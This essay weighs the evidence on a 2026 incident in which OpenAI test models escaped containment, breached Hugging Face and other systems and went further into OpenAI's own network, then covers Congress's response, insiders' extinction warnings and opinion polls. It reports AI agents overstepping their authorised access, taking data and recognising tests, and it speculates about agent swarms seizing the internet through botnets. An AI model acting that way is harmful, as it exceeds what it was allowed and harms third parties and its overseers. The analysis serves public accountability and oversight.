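Hugging Face's disclosure strongly corroborates OpenAI's account. The company worked from its own records, so it did not depend on OpenAI for evidence. It could not have fitted its story to OpenAI's, because it published first and did not know that OpenAI was involved. It also had little to gain from announcing that intruders had reached its internal data. OpenAI's later account had to match the target, rough date and kind of attacker already on record.

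Goldman's arithmetic for two witnesses shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader on 16 July thinks Hugging Face is equally likely to have been right that an AI agent attacked it or to have mistaken human hackers for one. If Hugging Face was right, there might be a one in ten chance that OpenAI would turn out to be the source and admit it. If Hugging Face was wrong, there might be a one in a thousand chance that OpenAI would find its own models attacking the same company in the same week. OpenAI's admission is then 100 times as likely if Hugging Face was right, so the reader's confidence in Hugging Face's account should rise from 50% to about 99%. The House committee's letter about Anthropic, by contrast, is almost no evidence for Anthropic's account, because the committee would probably have written the same letter whether or not the account was accurate.

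OpenAI probably did not claim a famous attack falsely to show off its models, though in theory it could have. It was admitting to something that Senator Richard Blumenthal later said could be a federal crime, and Hugging Face could check the admission against its logs.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that, in their first accounts, the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's fuller account in August included elements of both. Small early differences are, if anything, a sign that the companies had not agreed on a story beforehand.

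OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts were less independent of each other after 21 July. OpenAI contributed to the long technical timeline that Hugging Face published later that month, and it gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. The short disclosure of 16 July is therefore better evidence on the points it covers than the more detailed timeline. Other companies confirmed a few further details. Modal Labs, for example, said that the agent had also reached its platform, though the cause was a customer's unsecured program and Modal's own systems were intact.

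### What still rested on OpenAI's word

Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its own computers, but not what had happened on OpenAI's. For that, the public had to rely on OpenAI to say

- which models took part, and that the main one was a research prototype it had never meant to release
- what it had instructed the models to do, and which safeguards it had reduced for the test
- when its staff first noticed that something was wrong
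- whether its models had escaped from other tests.

OpenAI also said the models were fixated on passing the test. Hugging Face's records give this some support. One of its engineers, Adrien Carreira, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated the destructive commands it issued.

People who knew the field wanted more details from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, posted a list of 13 points to investigate. A few days later, Hugging Face published its timeline, which ran to 23 printed pages, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its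 original post. Forlini contrasted the two in the headline of a second article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to this account, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then the attack had been over for about a week, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly. OpenAI had written in July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which might suggest that it had caught the attack itself. OpenAI also disclosed in August that an internal team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but that the managers who handled a related security incident in July had not understood its significance.

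These admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more believable. They also show how much a company can leave out of its first account without saying anything obviously false.

### The outside reviewers

OpenAI named three outside organisations. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's network and elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour and published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's report.

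This was more outside scrutiny than is publicly known in the espionage case, but the reviewers depended on OpenAI for much of their evidence. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that OpenAI had picked the reviewers and given them six days of supervised access. Casar (2026) wrote that they had not seen all the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not investigate the first signs of trouble in May, or the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers had warned that their analysis, which relied partly on AI, might contain errors. METR listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

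Blumenthal (2026) cited a report in The New York Times that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data from only one week. The one-week figure doesn't match Casar's eighteen days. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused the reviewers anything.

According to Blumenthal, other researchers then discovered, without OpenAI's help, nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The signatures alone prove little, because anyone can sign a post with someone else's name. But the posts were on a public site, so OpenAI could not limit which weeks investigators saw. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. If they were right, OpenAI had left a significant part of the story out of its public account.

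### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the breach as evidence that the danger is "no longer theoretical". It also cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

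The breach gave Lieu and Moran a much better argument for the bill, but it did not inspire it. The text of Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to suspend or shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown after such an incident and would have to verify that the company had complied. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

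The bill might not have covered the breach its sponsors cited. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that this no longer counted as structured testing once the models left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't say so. The bill also applies to companies that make the technology in question available to others, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype. The department could fix this second problem because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems, but it can't update the definition of an incident.

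A shutdown switch would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to shut down. The reporting rule might be more useful, since the government would learn more. Outsiders might not, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom of information laws.

The law professor Kate Klonick made a related criticism on 29 July in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She accepts that the breach was real but argues that OpenAI described its own failure of control as a display of its models' power. She thinks legislators who accept that description will favour a kill switch, when the actual problem was a company that lowered its safeguards, contained its models badly and had no duty to tell anyone. She prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to third parties, and she notes that most AI rules don't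 cover internal testing.

OpenAI's August report supports much of this, including the warning signs that the company missed. It gives less support to Klonick's remark that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", since the models had also found previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face confirmed that the breach happened, but Congress could not tell from that whether to blame the models' abilities or the company's carelessness, which call for different remedies.

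### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for information over the next two months. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on 31 July. Casar sent a list of questions on 10 August, and OpenAI answered on 31 August, largely by pointing to material that it and others had already published. Casar called the answer insufficient. His follow-up letter lists nine unresolved matters, including how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, what happened to the data they took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency. He also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. Blumenthal sent seven more questions on 9 September.

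Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation the same week. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded a wide range of documents by 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, in Axios). Hawley objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, and said it was reckless to continue testing after staff had seen agents misbehave. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, points out that the evidence of recklessness came from OpenAI's own account. Hawley's letter also cites Anthropic researchers' warnings of human extinction, so his reasons for investigating a well-documented event included a forecast that nobody can check.

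OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans answered senators' inquiries by saying the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered Hawley's 16 questions by early December.

The better-corroborated incident produced more specific demands. In 2025 Murphy called for regulation in general and the House committee asked for a witness. In 2026 legislators asked about particular dates, logs and credentials, and about the limits on particular reviewers. They could be this specific partly because Hugging Face, OpenAI and the reviewers had published so many details. That gives companies an incentive to disclose less, since OpenAI's detailed account supplied the material for an investigation, while Anthropic's thinner one led to an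 invitation to testify.

Corroboration may not be the main reason for the difference. In the espionage case, foreign spies did the hacking and Anthropic caught them, whereas in 2026 OpenAI's own models did the hacking. Congress was also much more worried about AI by then. A letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic helps separate these explanations. It concerns three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 and seems to have found largely by reviewing its own records. Casar's questions are about as detailed as those he sent to OpenAI. For example, he asked whether anyone had been monitoring the models during each incident, and how. The level of detail in legislators' questions may therefore depend more on whether the company was responsible for an incident than on whether a victim confirmed it.

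## The insiders' warnings of September 2026 and the response in Congress

Members of Congress were still questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic turned their attention to human extinction. The researcher, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He published no documents or test results to support his warning, but several colleagues publicly agreed with it, and within five days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agreed too.

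### From the resignation to Amodei's essay

On the evening of 8 September, Coxon posted a seven-message thread on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the thread, including his statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

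Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at over 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

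Fortune (2026) counts at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023, but far fewer people read them. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, puts Coxon's first message at 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. paddo thinks the gap is due to the colleagues' replies. The Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, so Coxon had clearly planned the publicity, though this doesn't affect whether he was right.

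On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed three steps:

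1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

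### What would check Coxon's claims

Coxon made claims about what AI developers believe, how two companies behave and what AI will do. His colleagues' agreement is good evidence about the developers' beliefs, some evidence about Anthropic's behaviour and very little evidence about what AI will do.

Developers can speak for their own beliefs, and Hubinger and Marks also hear their colleagues' opinions. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, which suggests wider concern. But somebody can want slower progress without expecting extinction, and people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply to him than people who didn't. An anonymous survey of everyone at both companies, asking about a defined event and date, would be much better evidence. It could also test Marks's remark about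 seniority. Checking Coxon's further claim, that executives express more fear in private than in public, would require internal messages or sworn testimony.

The wording of the belief is also as loose as that of the 2023 extinction statement, because even a person who puts the chance at 1% believes that AI "could" kill everyone. Hubinger's figure covers a longer period than Coxon's sentence, too, since the end of 2030 was a little over four years away and "the next decade" probably means ten years. If a 10% risk is the same every year for ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 is

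1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) = 0.044

or about 4%. The summary at the head of paddo's post nevertheless gives Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade".

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic behave responsibly is partly a matter of judgement, but that judgement rests on facts that someone with access could establish, such as how long each company tests a model before staff start using it, whether managers have overruled the safety team, and whether either company has dropped a precaution because a rival was ahead. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is useful evidence because he leads the work that would produce one and has nothing obvious to gain by denying that it exists. Marks, who like Hubinger was speaking from outside OpenAI, described a plan of sorts, which is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

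Coxon wrote that superhuman AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", revolutionise any field overnight and acquire real power. Outsiders can test new models against well-defended networks, but no result would refute a claim that uses the words "soon" and "anything". He gave the Wall Street Journal a date, saying that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). An uneventful 2027 would not refute that claim either, because he said only that it could happen.

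The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) writes in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that anyone making a dated forecast of this kind must define the event, then argue separately that dangerous capabilities will exist by the date, that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will eliminate humanity. Evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack supports only part of that argument.

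Hubinger and Marks have probably seen failures in unreleased models that outsiders have not, so their opinion about the danger carries some weight. But they work where Coxon did and know the same arguments, and people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Their endorsements are therefore far from independent, unlike those in Goldman's arithmetic. Insiders have also been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, Amodei described that process as only starting.

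Amodei's forecast is easier to test than Coxon's. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Before that period ends in September 2027, testers could measure how far agents spread through a large simulated network and whether defenders can remove them. Amodei gave no probability, and a swarm might have the ability but never get the chance to use it.

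### Forlini's complaint and Coxon's answers

In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected that the post was vague, "with no proof, and no specific examples" that the public and regulators could easily act on. Coxon had not shared emails or screenshots, identified a project that somebody could shut down, or described a time when executives ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

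The complaint is stronger against Coxon's claim about the companies' behaviour, where an accusation of irresponsibility needs examples, than against his claim about beliefs, for which Hubinger and Marks supplied the evidence within about a day. Forlini also wrote that Coxon had suggested no new legislation, but Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, without explaining how it would work.

Coxon weakened his case when he told Axios in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So his charge against Anthropic was mainly that it had joined a race it should have stayed out of, and he gave no example of a skipped test. The Next Web similarly read the thread as a complaint that the safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, not that it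 was fake.

He told Axios that models often recognise that they are being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", and that several companies' models had been involved in hacking incidents. Other people can examine both pieces of evidence, and researchers outside the companies had already reported them. His remark in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* (2026) that AI development "doesn't look that different" from the film *Terminator* added nothing anyone could check.

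### What giving up equity shows

Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios reports that he worked there for four months. paddo cites a report that he joined in July and critics who say he stayed six weeks, in which case his shares were more than four months from vesting. Anthropic's staff records would show how long he worked there, but on either account he gave up shares by leaving.

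A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be less likely to make it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Coxon believes his warning. If one in 20 researchers who believed it would resign and give up their shares, but only one in 200 who didn't, believers are ten times as likely to make that sacrifice. Coxon's resignation should then raise the listener's confidence that he is sincere to about 91%.

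A listener who is certain that Coxon is sincere must still judge how much more often researchers like him come to believe in the danger when it is real than when it is not. Suppose the listener started with even odds that the danger is real. If 60% of such researchers would believe in it when it was real and 40% when it was not, Coxon's belief raises the listener's confidence in the danger from 50% to 60%. If Coxon had given up ten times as much money, that confidence would be no higher, because the listener is already certain that he is sincere.

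Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which the phrase "gave up his equity" leaves out. Those shares might fall if Congress restricted AI, or rise if investors took his warning as a sign of how powerful the technology was. But he said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was also giving up future pay.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, which is consistent with believing what they wrote. Marks wrote that he works on safety in the hope of reducing the chance of extinction, which gives someone who fears extinction a reason to stay. Coxon himself thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and carried on because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

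### Secrecy agreements

Employees often can't lawfully publish the kind of evidence that Forlini wanted. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose internal information, which would normally include emails, screenshots and unpublished test results. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is accurate and based on public information. An insider bound only by confidentiality can publish an opinion but not the evidence for it, so readers can't tell the warning apart from one made without evidence.

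These agreements became a public issue in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", had refused to sign. OpenAI apologised and said it would release former staff from the terms. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously.

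The letter asked companies for four commitments. They would not use non-disparagement terms to stop criticism about risks, would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and would support a culture of open criticism. They would also not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, though the signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

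That was still a problem for someone in Coxon's position. No law forbids companies from racing towards superintelligence. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job involves catastrophic risk, so it probably doesn't protect a pretraining researcher who posts on X. But secrecy can't explain the lack of examples from Anthropic, since Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety in this way.

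### What members of Congress proposed

Within three days of the post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes federal lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Their proposals included

- a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence
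- a bipartisan select committee on AI, from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat
- a special session of Congress on AI, from Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican
- the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu had introduced in July.

Sanders was already drafting his bill before Coxon resigned, according to paddo, and Lieu's was two months old. The warning mostly added urgency to existing proposals rather than producing new ones. A pause would be extremely costly and makes sense only if the danger is large, so its supporters needed the forecast to be roughly right, but even somebody who doubted the forecast could reasonably support a select committee. With subpoena power, the committee could demand the emails and test records that Coxon hadn't published.

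Not every Democrat was persuaded. The ranking member of one committee (its senior member from the minority party) told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is a reasonable shortcut for a legislator who hears many alarming forecasts and sees few come true, but it would also lead them to dismiss a correct warning of something unprecedented. The member also favoured a select committee, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning extensively about AI.

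Republicans controlled both chambers, and their leaders showed little urgency. The House had four more working days before a six-week recess for the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance urged caution. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, doubted that a Congress that couldn't pass a budget could regulate AI.

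Twenty organisations, among them Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Kokotajlo also signed the letter, which the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI 2026).

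The signatories wrote that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts should have made it "clear" that advanced AI poses catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. They also wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". If the second statement is true, the first is hard to justify. But this lack of insight is a good argument for the audits, and a senator who puts the chance of extinction near zero could accept that argument after the Hugging Face breach.

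### The regulatory capture argument

Many critics thought the companies were citing the danger to get rules that suited them. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". By 23 September, when Raw Story reported his comments, he was accusing the companies of rent-seeking, which means using politics, for example through regulatory capture, to obtain profits they could not earn through competition.

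Rules that apply to every developer can still help a large company compete with smaller ones. A required audit costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion and 10% from one that brings in $500 million. The large company loses even less if it already does what the law requires. Frightening forecasts make legislators more willing to pass a law. Because legislators lack the expertise to write the details, they turn to the companies that made the forecasts.

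Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

Karpf's most specific objection concerns the embedded evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that salary, to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, somebody with a stake in Anthropic will probably be paying them. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there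 because the government requires it. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

In the American Prospect article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) focus on Amodei's second step. They argue that competitors that agree to slow down together are behaving like a cartel, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending so heavily that a shared slowdown might suit them financially. They would rather the government used existing laws. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) adds that talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. His evidence is mostly about timing. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the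 extinction warning in September 2023 and, by his account, pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. The timing would look the same if she had other reasons for doing so.

Most of this evidence shows that the companies have an interest in the rules, which nobody disputes. It doesn't show that they invented or exaggerated the danger, and a rule that benefits Anthropic may still protect the public. Karpf's comparison with banks also leaves out Amodei's call for governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. But Amodei did not propose that the government employ the evaluators, so the objection about their pay and independence still applies.

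The companies also wanted different things. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical of them, as were Democrats and safety groups, who thought the talks risked letting the industry police itself. The organisations behind the letter of 16 September, most of which have nothing to sell, wanted stricter rules than the companies did. Legislators who took the warnings seriously but distrusted the companies could have used the letter as a starting point.

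The best evidence for the capture argument appeared a month later. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be very hard if the company held most of the evidence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

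A private draft is more revealing than an essay because the company wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to compare it with the company's warnings. This draft is consistent with Karpf's prediction that the details would favour Anthropic. It doesn't fit well with the theory that Anthropic stokes fear to obtain rules heavy enough to crush its rivals, since the draft was lighter than the alternative. A company might write such a draft because it wanted mild federal rules in place of stricter state ones, or because it sincerely feared catastrophe but thought a Republican Congress would pass only a modest bill. Later drafts might help to distinguish these explanations, particularly if Anthropic accepted stricter terms once it became clear that they could pass.

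### Where things stood in early December

Axios reported on 24 October that lawmakers were irritated. By early December Congress does not appear to have passed any law regulating frontier models, and no special session is known to have met. The select committee had looked more promising in September, when most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. But House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won a majority, and many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027.

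The White House did more than Trump's remark about a conspiracy had suggested it would. In his follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits it with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also writes that the White House advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic had by then voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

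In the same essay Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and so opposed the bill that Sanders and Casar had promised. The organisations that wrote to the Senate had asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, but December's draft federal bill would have overridden state laws.

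## What polls and experiments show about the effect on opinion

At least six national polls on AI came out in the month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and all of them found widespread worry. It is harder to tell whether the insiders' warnings caused that worry, because Americans were worried about AI before September.

### The polls of September and October

The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63% up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026)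 reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" overstates the result, since someone who sees a moderate risk at some unspecified time may not be frightened by it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own, which was the danger Coxon and Dario Amodei had mainly warned about.

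Most people also wanted AI companies to slow down, but the share varied with the options each poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

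### Five questions about the same danger

Polls from before the resignation also found many people worried about extinction. In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, which Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* described as "most Americans". In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in which only 27% thought extinction likely.

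| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | It is likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
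| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

It is much more likely that these polls measured different things than that opinion swung so widely. Comparing only the second and last rows would suggest that fear of extinction rose by 28 points in six months, a rise that a reader might credit to the warnings. The same method would suggest that fear fell by 26 points between October 2025 and June 2026, a period in which Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release.

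A difference between two polls combines any real change in opinion with the effects of wording, sampling and chance, and readers can't separate these from the percentages alone. Here the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can truthfully say they are concerned about it, but not that it is likely. Quinnipiac's question was particularly easy to agree with, because it asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The Argument also polled registered voters, while the others polled adults. Wording probably also explains why rival polls on California's SB 1047 differed by 50 points within about five weeks in 2024.

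Comparisons between polls on the speed of AI development can easily mislead. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in February 2026. The AP-NORC figure in October was 64%. The two organisations asked different questions of different people, so differences in wording could mask a real change in opinion. In early May, YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents agreed, so the overall figure must have been lower than 71%.

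### Questions that pollsters repeated

When a pollster asks the same question twice, a change in the answers can't be due to wording. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys cover only one point in time.

YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race since spring 2023, when it surveyed 20,810 adults. The later results come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 poll in the previous table.

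| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, came out between the first two polls, but concern was no higher in November 2023 than in April. Concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. "AI 2027" and Claude Opus 4, with its stricter safeguards against biological weapons, appeared in those months, but there was also much other AI news. By the start of April 2026, days before Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, concern had fallen back to about the same level as three years earlier.

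Pew asks a broader question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that ever since. The extinction statement was published in that period, but the public also first used ChatGPT in those months. Pew's latest poll, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, came more than two months after the Mythos announcement and found no clear change from the year before.

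Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). After the September warnings, the figure was 53%, so the rise came before the warnings and they did not add to it. However, the question is a poor test of Coxon's message in particular, because someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about how AI will affect their daily life.

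The polling company Ipsos came closest to measuring opinion just before and just after the resignation. It questioned 1,277 adults for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Ipsos began asking in March. Each poll has its own sampling error, and the errors combine. If August's margin was also three points, the margin for the change is

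√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. The headline's "new high" is accurate, but the rise is small enough to be due to chance.

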